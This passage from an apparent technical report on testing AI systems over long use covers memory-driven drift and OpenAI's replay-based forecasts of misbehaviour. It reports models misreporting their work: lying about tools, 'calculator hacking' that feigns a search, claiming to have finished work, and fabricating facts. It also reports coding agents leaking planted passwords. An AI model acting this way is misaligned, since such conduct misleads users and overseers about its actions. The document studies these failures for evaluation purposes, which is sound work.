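A second experiment did not need a judge because the researchers planted unique strings as passwords in coding agents' files and checked whether the agents exposed them. They gave the agents 20 probes after 0, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the exposure rate was 0 without the notes and between 0.10 and 0.35 with 20,000 tokens. The material that caused the failure was the same each time, so the notes must have made the agents less careful with it. This is good evidence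 that harmless history can matter, although each probe accounts for 5 percentage points and 20,000 tokens is a short history for a coding agent.

### Order and content

A longer history differs from a shorter one in both the content and the order of its interactions. To separate the two effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the interactions while keeping the length and the probes fixed. In one version they rearranged blocks of 50 interactions, keeping the order within each block, and in the other they shuffled every interaction individually. For most designs, the violation rate still rose with length in both versions. The main exception was MemTree, which arranges memories in a tree. Its rate fell substantially under the full shuffle. The researchers conclude that the accumulated content causes most of the increase.

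If the order of sessions matters little, a tester can join sessions from several similar users into a history longer than any in the logs, or rearrange the same sessions into many different histories. However, this does not add new kinds of content. Ten sessions can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, but together they provide only ten sessions' worth of evidence about what users do.

The shuffling result covers email assistants whose incoming messages did not depend on their replies. In ordinary conversation, a user's messages do depend on the system's replies, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect this feedback to make it harder to predict how a system will change. A user who received a wrong answer in one session may spend the next session correcting it. If the tester puts the correction first, or pairs it with a model that answered correctly, the history no longer makes sense.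 Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a request for personal information can become more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, so the same exchanges may do different harm in a different order. Their position paper reports no measurements, but a test with a shuffled history could not show such an effect.

Order also matters for fast weights, as in the delta-rule example. Apparently no one has repeated the shuffling experiment on a language model that keeps its weight changes between sessions.

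A cautious tester would move whole sessions and keep each correction after the statement it corrects. Before recombining sessions on a large scale, the tester can run a few histories in several orders and compare the results probe by probe, since two orders could produce the same number of failures on different probes.

### Probing at increasing lengths

When the settling time is unknown, the tester has to measure it. A reasonable schedule is to probe the system after 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 turns in each of several independent histories. Each length after 10 is about three times the one before, so a few probes cover both fast and slow changes. The tester plots the failure rate against length and extends the histories until the curve is flat or the budget runs out.

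Continuing each history from the previous checkpoint takes much less computation than replaying it from the start. Al-Tawaha and colleagues reset the memory and replayed the history for every checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 200 interactions, testing a 4,000-interaction history this way takes 42,000 interactions, while a single continuous run takes 4,000. A continuous run is only valid if the probes do not change the system's state, so the tester must pause updates during each probe.

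The tester should decide what counts as a flat failure rate before looking at the results. With 40 independent probes at each length and a failure rate of 0.3, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two lengths is about 20 percentage points, which is larger than many real changes. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 650 probes per length, though usually fewer if the tester reuses the same probes at each length. In the coding experiment, GPT-5.4's failure rate on one platform levelled off at 0.10, or 2 failures in 20 probes. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

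A slow change can also look flat. If a memory with γ = 0.9999 starts empty and receives similar inputs at every step, it reaches 1% of its final size after 100 steps, about 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. It grows by less than one percentage point of that final size between steps 500 and 600, so a test that compares those two points could miss the change.

### Why a flat curve covers only the range tested

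Thornton and colleagues trained FRANK and five other designs on sequences of 5 to 20 digits and tested them on sequences of up to two million. At ten times the training length, a standard recurrent network was as accurate as FRANK, at about 97%. At 100,000 times, the trained copies of that recurrent network scored between 10% and 30%. Across the six designs, 13 trained networks were at least 90% accurate at ten times the training length. At 100,000 times, seven of those were perfect and two had fallen to chance. One copy of FRANK dropped to a stable accuracy of 67.6% at roughly 2,700 digits, so a test that ended at 2,000 would have missed the change. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial. Two of the three researchers also work for the company that makes FRANK, but the finding that some networks fail late does not depend on how FRANK compares with the other designs.

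A system can fail much sooner. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a network trained on 2 to 10 swaps was 99.4% accurate on 11 to 19 swaps, 35.1% on 20 to 40, and close to chance on 40 to 80.

For fast weights, *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) compares several small language models with a reference model that attends only to a sliding window of recent text. The fast-weight models were trained on texts of 32,000 tokens. One fast-weight design, LaCT, predicted text better than the reference until about 85,000 tokens, and two others did so up to 128,000. The comparison needs a reference because later text is easier to predict even when a model cannot see the earlier part, much as the Enron emails became more dangerous with or without memory. These measurements cover only prediction within a single text, so they don't show whether refusals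 last equally long.

Testers who know a system's design can predict some late changes. For example, the system may start to summarise when its context window fills up, a store may reach its size limit, or a slow-updating block in a model such as Hope may make its first update. Test results may stay flat until such a point and change right after it, so testers can place probes before and after each one. Less predictable changes are still possible, and a system can also settle into different states after two histories of equal length.

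The tester also needs to know how much deployed use lies beyond the longest history tested. In the invented service with 10,000 users, a test that stops at 1,000 turns doesn't cover the last 4,000 turns of each of the 100 heavy users, which make up 52% of all turns. The tester can only extrapolate the failure rate for those turns, even if the curve is flat up to turn 1,000.

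## Replaying logged conversations

A company that already runs an assistant has records of real conversations at every length its users have reached. It can use them to test a *candidate model*, which is a model it plans to release, through *replay*, which means running logged inputs or conversations through the candidate. OpenAI has built a replay method called Deployment Simulation. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reported how well the method's forecasts matched the behaviour users later encountered.

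### From a logged message to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4 while GPT-5.2 is still in service. It draws user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, with every eligible message equally likely to be chosen. In one conversation, it might draw the fourth of seven user messages. OpenAI keeps the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discards GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes its own reply to the fourth message, but this reply is never shown to the user.

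An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team adds any important ones to its list and finalises a grading prompt for each category. GPT-5 Thinking then grades each new reply, and the share it flags in a category is the forecast rate for that category. If OpenAI releases the candidate, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with it. The team then checks whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed ones.

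In the notation used earlier for failure rates, replay estimates

R̂ = Σ d_old(z, x) f_new(z, x)

where z is the conversation so far and x is the latest message. The failure probabilities are the candidate's own, but the mix of states and inputs comes from the older model's users. Because every turn has the same chance of selection, R̂ is an average over turns, as R is. Replay therefore includes the effect of context on behaviour, which a test from the fresh state leaves out.

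Williams and colleagues call this a single-turn approximation, since it doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new reply. In preliminary experiments, they let the simulation continue for several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason in text before they answer. These four deployments gave three forecasts, because each new model replied to its predecessor's prefixes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The GPT-5.4 forecast covered 20 categories, 11 of them kinds of disallowed content and most of the rest kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies,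 were:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

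The first three rows show results a developer would want. Before the outcomes were known, replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple and that needless requests for confirmation would fall by about half. The forecasts in the last three rows failed, and in each case GPT-5.2's old rate predicted the outcome better.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. That test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, so three releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Replay's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

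The margin depends partly on one category, extremism, which supplies three of the 13 comparisons. No model failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so that test produced three ties, which the study counts as wrong answers. Replay got all three right, but from very few cases. For GPT-5.4, its estimates rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which corresponds to about one and then two flagged replies in a sample of 200,000, after the small statistical adjustment the study applies to its counts. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

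Across all 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how much the forecasts add. Observed rates for GPT-5.4 ran from 2 to 322 per 100,000, and most of that spread comes from lasting differences between categories. In every model, for example, fabricated facts are common and talk of being tested is rare. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with observed rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts it at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or about 7.

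### Assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. It requires only the monitoring that a company already does. Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but overall it did not (p = 0.66).

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the penalty per reply is

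−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower penalty is better. Replay had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but the test used the average difference, and three categories dominated that. In units of 0.00001 per reply, replay did worse than the old rates by 100 on fabricated facts and by 57 on calculator hacking, and better by 97 on lying about tools. The other 17 categories together added a loss of about 5. A result that depends so heavily on three categories can't show that replay is useless. It does mean that the study failed to demonstrate a general gain.

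Replay had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which OpenAI considers the most important categories to forecast. But the old rate's error is the size of the change, so choosing categories with large changes also chooses the ones where the old rate did badly. Replay was closer in only three of the nine categories with smaller changes. A developer deciding on a release doesn't yet know which categories will have large changes.

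The accuracy of any such forecast may also be limited. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates within each deployment and found that the median variation under a single model was larger than the median change from one model to the next. System-prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment account for an unknown part of the variation under each model. The largest changes, though, tended to come with new models. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from a long historical window and now think the most recent traffic may have been a better choice.

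### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behavior that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Calculator hacking was replay's best result as a method of discovery and its worst as a method of measurement.

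The audit found the behaviour in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. This supports auditing replays, because nobody had listed the category when GPT-5.1 came out, and a new model's reply can show a habit that is absent from the logged conversation. The support is limited because the audit was retrospective and the behaviour was common.

For GPT-5.4, replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied that the rate would fall by about 85%, but it roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay environment and the live product. They accept that errors of this size limit the method's reliability in its current form.

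The study also tested whether GPT-5.4 had brought any new kind of misalignment into ChatGPT, and found none. That conclusion covers only behaviour that occurs at least 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, or about 20 times in the sample of 700,000. It also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more, which the study supports with only one example, calculator hacking. OpenAI gives a lower limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages for the forecasts. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

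### When the team fixed its forecasts

Forecasts are more convincing if the forecaster can't adjust them afterwards. OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team made without seeing the outcomes but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

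After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates too weak. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Both had favoured replay, and the team corrected them. The study reports all three versions:

| Version of the forecasts | Categories won against old rates | p | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p |
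|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The first row matters most for using replay in release decisions, and neither of its comparisons is statistically significant. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, since it depends on corrections they made after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for making the whole sequence public, because readers could not have seen how much the result moved from the corrected numbers alone.

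According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company could not fairly compare its forecasts for the next release, GPT-5.5, with the outcomes because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore still the only release for which OpenAI had published forecasts that it fixed before seeing the outcomes and later scored.

The GPT-5.6 card instead compares replays of the new and old models on the same prefixes, so that a bias affecting both largely cancels. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5 had, but with 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two such changes could be due to chance.

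A developer could also multiply the old model's observed rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For harassment in GPT-5.4, this gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 ≈ 54, much closer to the observed 63 than the direct forecast of 36.5. Across all nine disallowed-content categories, the same calculation improves four forecasts, worsens three and leaves two almost unchanged. The bias evidently varies too much between categories, or between models, for a simple ratio to remove it.

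The card also describes sampling conversations uniformly and having the new model regenerate the final reply in each, whereas Williams and colleagues sampled individual user messages. If OpenAI means this literally, the new design underrepresents long conversations, as Chatterji and colleagues' sample did. Final replies may also be unusual, because people often stop when they have what they wanted or when they give up. For a system whose behaviour changes over a conversation, the two designs could give quite different rates.

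OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to ChatGPT's logs. To find out whether public data could replace those logs, Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT transcripts from 2023 and 2024, and had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in each. Forecasts from these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than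 chance but still wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Replaying WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, even though the conversations predate the behavior. An outside group could therefore have discovered this problem without private data.

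The method did much worse in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. They suggest that WildChat contains too little tool use and too few long tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat may be adequate for estimating how a model answers ordinary questions, but it has few long conversations for studying accumulated context.

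Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps graders recognise deception. When Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat test without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger increase for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

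Researchers can also use public data to compare models from different companies, which don't share their logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked an OpenAI model to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll offer two interpretations. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high or, more cautiously, both methods may mostly pick up common faults such as poor refusals and invented facts. The second seems more likely, since short chats contain few opportunities for serious misbehaviour.

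### Conversations missing from the logs

The ChatGPT forecasts used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, traffic from developers' own applications, and any conversation with a file attached. The last exclusion was due to a technical limitation, and the others concern privacy or the choice of product. Before the analysis, software removed account identifiers and identifying details from the text, and the study published only totals and rates.

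Each exclusion could bias the rates. People may choose a temporary chat for the subjects they least want on record. Enterprise customers probably bring longer, more specialised work, and a conversation about an attached contract gives the model more chances to misreport what it has read. Suppose the excluded conversations make up 10% of traffic and fail five times as often as the rest. The true failure rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times the rate in the logs. If they make up half of traffic, it is three times the logged rate. Weighting can't correct this bias, just as it can't correct for the banned accounts missing from Chatterji and colleagues' sample.

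Checking the forecasts after release doesn't reveal the bias either, because OpenAI applied the same filters to the new model's traffic. The score of 12 correct directions out of 13 and the correlation of 0.91 measure how well one filtered sample predicts another. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as most representative of the filtered traffic. To learn more about the excluded traffic, a company could run the graders inside an enterprise customer's own systems, with the customer's permission, and export only the counts.

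WildChat has a different selection problem. Its contributors explicitly agreed to publication, so they knew strangers might read what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll expected such people to avoid sensitive subjects. The errors were moderate, which suggests that this matters less than one might fear for common failures, but is weak evidence about rare and private ones.

### One reply is not a user's history

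Deployment Simulation reproduces the state held in a conversation's context, but not state that built up over earlier conversations. Suppose a user tells an assistant in her third session that she is a pharmacist and wants no warnings about doses, and the assistant stores a note. In her fortieth session she asks about a dose for her child. The log of that session contains only the question. A candidate model given this log may add a warning that the deployed assistant, which has the note, leaves out. Replay would then record a safe reply where the real one was unsafe, and a larger sample of single sessions would repeat the error.

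The simplest remedy is to save the user's stored notes along with the conversation and give both to the candidate. This would be quite accurate for the first day after a release, when the candidate is still working from the old model's notes. It becomes less accurate as the candidate adds and rewrites notes. To forecast behaviour six months later, the tester has to start from an early state of the notes, run the user's sessions in order and let the candidate update the notes after each one.

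If a model changes its own weights during use, a candidate with different slow weights has to process the whole history itself, because the old model's fast weights will generally be meaningless in it. OpenAI's published tests all concern models whose weights stay fixed during use. The finding that extra simulated turns made little difference comes from single conversations with those models, so it can't rule out an error that grows over a hundred sessions.

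Linked sessions also make the privacy problem harder. Removing account identifiers can make it impossible to tell which conversations came from the same person. A company could replace each identifier with a random code and keep the sessions in order, but a person is easier to recognise from a long history than from a single chat. An employer mentioned in March, an illness in May and a street name in August may together identify someone, even if none of the three conversations would do so alone. People who agreed to let their conversations be used to improve models haven't clearly agreed to have two years of them assembled and run through an experimental system.

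Removing personal details can also damage the test. If the software replaces a daughter's name with "[NAME]" in one session and a made-up name in the next, the assistant can't connect the two, and its memory will differ from what it would have built in real use. Using the same replacement for a person throughout each history would avoid this, provided the software recognises every mention of that person.

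Excluding sessions affects linked histories more than single conversations. If one session in ten has an attachment and the sessions are independent, filtering out attachments removes 10% of sessions but leaves only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) of 50-session histories complete. The tester can either drop nearly all the long histories or keep them with sessions missing, and a missing session may be the one in which the assistant stored a note that later sessions depend on. In practice, attachments cluster among certain users, so more histories would be complete, but they would come from people who rarely share files.

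Both versions of Deployment Simulation that OpenAI described for ChatGPT in June and July 2026 regenerate a single reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues come closer to replaying a whole history in their memory experiments, where they ran an assistant through years-old mailboxes in order, but those emails did not depend on anything the assistant wrote. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets of long interactions that use tools and span several sessions. To test accumulated state, such a dataset would also have to record the order of each person's sessions, their feedback and the contents of the memory store at known points, so that a tester could check whether a replayed history leads to a similar state.

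## When another model wrote the history

A tester who replays a long history has to decide who writes the assistant's side. The history is *on-policy* if the tested model wrote that side and *off-policy* if another model or a person did. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Before a model's release, the logs contain only off-policy history. After release, the model accumulates mostly on-policy history, apart from any stored notes from its predecessor.

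There are two ways to turn a log into a state for the candidate. The first keeps the old model's replies:

z(t+1) = U(z(t), x_log(t), y_log(t), r_log(t))

The second keeps only the user's turns and feedback, and lets the candidate write its own replies:

z(t+1) = U(z(t), x_log(t), y(t), r_log(t)), with y(t) ~ p(· | z(t), x_log(t))

In deployment, the feedback r(t) and the next input x(t+1) would both depend on what the candidate had just written. Keeping the other model's replies keeps the conversation coherent, but the candidate's state is then built on text it did not write. If the tester keeps only the user's turns and lets the candidate write its own replies, the user ends up responding to replies that are no longer in the conversation.

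### One dialogue, two wrong memories

Suppose a user asks an assistant with a memory store to plan three dinners. The old model suggests lentil soup, salmon and mushroom risotto. The user asks it to change the second dish because she can't eat it, and it replaces the salmon with chicken. She calls the plan perfect and asks for another week.

The candidate behaves differently in two ways. It would have suggested lentil soup, bean chilli and salmon, in that order, and it asks why whenever a user rejects a food. In deployment, the user would have objected to the salmon and explained that she is allergic to fish and shellfish, and the candidate would have stored both allergies.

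If the tester keeps the old model's replies, the candidate reads that the user can't eat salmon and stores a note about fish. Nobody asked her why, so the note doesn't mention shellfish, and next week's plan may include prawns. If the tester keeps only the user's turns, her objection to the second dish now applies to the chilli. The candidate asks whether she is allergic to beans and receives the logged reply that everything is perfect. It may then store a bean allergy and leave the salmon on the menu. Either test could record a dangerous meal plan that this user would never have received.

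Logged replies can also hide real failures. Suppose the candidate has a 2% chance per turn of making an error that stays in its context. After 50 turns, about 64% of its own histories would contain at least one such error. A history filled with the old model's replies contains any errors that model made but none of the candidate's.

Who wrote the history matters even more when a model trains on its own output. Suppose a delta-rule memory holds a single number, starts at 0 and has a step size of 0.5. If each reply is 0.1 above the stored value and the memory then trains on that reply, the stored value rises by 0.05 per turn and reaches 1 after 20 turns. If the memory trains on logged replies of 0 instead, it stays at 0 and the tester sees no drift. Tandon and colleagues' model trains on its own answers, so it contains a similar loop. Apparently no one has published a comparison of on-policy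 and off-policy histories for a model that changes its weights during use.

### A comparison with human questioners

Research on question answering measured both distortions before chat assistants were common. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) had people question four models about passages the questioners could not see. They collected 1,446 conversations and compared the results with the usual benchmark, in which models answer logged questions and the history contains human-written answers. GraphFlow scored higher than a simpler BERT-based model on the benchmark, by 64.9 to 63.2 on a measure of word overlap, but the simpler model was correct more often in live conversations, by 82.6% to 81.0%.

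The researchers then put each model's own answers into the history but kept the logged questions. They examined 100 conversations with the best model and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. In 44% of these, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything. Another 39% didn't fit the conversation, and in the remaining 17% the correct answer had changed. Scores on the benchmark fell by 6.5 to 15.3 points.

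Despite the invalid questions, this version ranked all four models in the same order as the live conversations, which the version with human-written answers failed to do. Four models are too few to show that one method generally ranks better, but the result shows that a visibly broken conversation can still be useful for comparing models. The scores themselves would predict live accuracy poorly.

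Li and colleagues also tried to repair the questions automatically by replacing unclear references with names. Their program found invalid questions with 72% precision and recall. The repairs changed each model's overall score by at most 1.4 points, so unclear references were probably not the main reason for the drop. These models could only select a passage of text or decline to answer. A current assistant can also ask what the user means, but the user in a logged conversation cannot reply.

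### Weighting whole histories

Statistics offers a possible correction for off-policy histories. The tester keeps the old replies but gives more weight to histories that the candidate would have been likely to produce. The importance weight of a history is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the old model. Both probabilities include the user's choices. If users respond in the same way to the same conversation, those terms cancel and leave a product over the assistant's turns:

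w = Π p_new(y(t) | h(t)) / p_old(y(t) | h(t))

where h(t) is everything before reply t, including the user's latest message. Averaging the failures with these weights gives the right answer in expectation, provided that the old model had some chance of producing every history the candidate could produce.

Suppose a reply either asks a clarifying question or doesn't. The old model asks one half of the time, and the candidate asks one 61.2% of the time. A logged question then multiplies the weight by 0.612 / 0.5 = 1.224, and a reply without one multiplies it by 0.388 / 0.5 = 0.776. The average factor is 1, but the average squared factor is

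0.5 × 1.224² + 0.5 × 0.776² ≈ 1.05

If the turns are independent, the average squared weight after T turns is 1.05ᵀ. The effective sample size is roughly the number of histories divided by this figure, so it shrinks exponentially with length:

| Turns in each history | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 histories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 6,139 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 872 |
| 100 | 131 | 76 |
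| 200 | 17,292 | less than 1 |

At 100 turns, a typical history has a weight of about 0.08, and a few histories with very large weights bring the average up to 1. If the sample contains none of these few, the estimate can look stable and still be wrong. For a heavy user with 5,000 turns, the average squared weight is about 10¹⁰⁶. To keep at least half of the effective sample over that many turns, the candidate would have to ask questions between 49.4% and 50.6% of the time.

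The problem is much worse for real replies, which contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own ratio. An average squared factor of 1.01 per token multiplies to about 20 over a 300-token reply. Weighting also requires that the old model could have produced the same history. If GPT-5 never hacked its calculator, weighting its conversations could not have produced a realistic history for GPT-5.1.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, named this problem the *curse of horizon*, where the horizon is the length of the history. They note that dividing by the sum of the weights often reduces the variance but does not generally remove its exponential growth. Cutting the histories short also reduces the variance, but it introduces a bias that is hard to control. It also removes the later interactions, which a tester needs in order to see what happens after long use.

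A third variant weights each outcome only by the ratios up to that turn, since later replies can't affect it. This helps with early failures, but a failure at turn 100 is still weighted by all 100 ratios.

### Keeping only the replies that match

Logs from recommendation systems can yield an on-policy history. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested algorithms that choose a news story for each visitor and learn from clicks. Their logs came from a group of Yahoo visitors who had received randomly chosen stories.

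The method goes through the log one visit at a time. If the new algorithm picks the story the visitor saw, the tester keeps the visit, records whether the visitor clicked and lets the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise the tester skips the visit and leaves the algorithm's state unchanged. The algorithm therefore learns only from its own choices and the real responses to them. Li and colleagues proved that every resulting history has the same probability as it would in live use.

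The proof relies on two assumptions. The logging system must have chosen among the K stories uniformly at random, although a different random rule also works but requires more data. The visits must also be independent draws from the same population, so one visitor's response can't depend on what the algorithm showed before. With uniform choice, the tester needs KT logged visits on average to build a history of T visits. When about 20 stories are available at a time, the method discards 95% of the log.

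On the Yahoo front page, the estimated click rates were close to those in live tests. Algorithms that learned during the test also kept roughly the same relative performance as in live use. The researchers suspected that people who saw the same story repeatedly became less likely to click on it, which would violate the independence assumption, so they counted consecutive views of one story as a single visit.

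In a conversation, the assumption fails much more badly, because the user's next message depends on the last reply. The tester could keep a conversation only if the candidate matched the old model at every turn. If each turn had 20 equally likely replies, a ten-turn conversation would match about once in 10¹³ attempts, and free text allows far more than 20. The method might suit a system that has a shared state and serves many people who each make one short request, since that resembles the Yahoo setting.

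Li and colleagues also give an example that applies to any system with state. An algorithm chooses one of two stories based on its first visitor, then shows that story forever. Everyone would click on one story and nobody would click on the other. The average click rate over many runs is 50%, but each run gives either 0% or 100%, however long it lasts, so measuring the average requires repeated runs from the fresh state.

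### Weighting states instead of histories

Liu and colleagues propose comparing how often each model reaches a state, whatever route it takes. In their example, the old policy usually moves clockwise around a circle of positions, and the new one moves anticlockwise with the same probability. The two policies produce very different histories, so the history weights vary enormously. But both policies visit every position equally often, so the state weight is 1 and only the ratio for the latest step remains.

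This method works only if the next state depends solely on the current state and action, the states have a stable long-run distribution, and the log covers every state the new policy visits. An assistant's state can meet the first requirement if it includes the full conversation, the memory, and the user's situation. But then hardly any two users would share a state, and the log doesn't show how often the candidate would reach each one. If the memory only grows, the states also have no stable long-run distribution.

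State weights are also not guaranteed to give lower variance than whole-history weights over short histories. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed that under mild assumptions the variance of whole-history weights grows exponentially with length. With state weights, the variance can grow with only the square of the length if the process settles down and the weights stay within suitable limits. But in one of their two-step examples, the variance was 0.23 with whole-history weights and 0.32 with state weights, even though the state weights were exactly right.

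The difficulty is greater still when the tested system has a memory. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (2024) calls this the "curse of memory": the more information a policy's memory holds, the less of its behaviour a given log covers. In *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) proved a broader result for settings where logs don't reveal everything about the situation. If a method can check what the new policy would do only in histories from the log, it can't evaluate all history-dependent policies with an amount of data that grows at a manageable, polynomial rate.

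This is a worst-case result, so a particular assistant may be easier to evaluate. Zhang and Jiang also show a way around it by fitting a model of the environment to the logs and running the new policy in that model. For an assistant, this would mean building simulated users. Their guarantee requires the correct environment to be among the models the tester considers. It also requires either that the old policy ignored the past or that each observation alone gives useful evidence about the hidden situation. But an old assistant replied based on the whole conversation, and one message such as "yes, do that" gives little evidence about the user's circumstances. Whether an efficient method exists for that combination is an open question, and Zhang and Jiang suspect that none does.

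### Memory systems fed another model's conversations

No general correction is available, so testers need to know how much error off-policy histories cause. *AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) measured this for assistants that talk to a simulated user whose circumstances change over time. After each period, the assistant answers questions that depend on the user's current circumstances. The memory score rescales the assistant's accuracy so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the accuracy it reaches when the tester gives it the relevant facts.

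In the on-policy test, each system held its own conversations. In the off-policy test, it updated its memory from conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. The comparison of memory designs covered ten systems, all of which used GPT-4.1-mini to reply. Six of them show the pattern:

| Memory design | Score, own conversations | Score, GPT-4.1's conversations | Rank, own → GPT-4.1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| External notes, 4 recent messages kept, 30 notes retrieved | 0.291 | 0.253 | 1 → 4 |
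| Same, but 8 recent messages kept | 0.278 | 0.271 | 2 → 2 |
| Same as first, but 10 notes retrieved | 0.275 | 0.273 | 3 → 1 |
| Search over stored raw text | 0.227 | 0.241 | 8 → 6 |
| Whole conversation in context | 0.203 | 0.198 | 9 → 10 |
| Notes kept in context | 0.172 | 0.199 | 10 → 9 |

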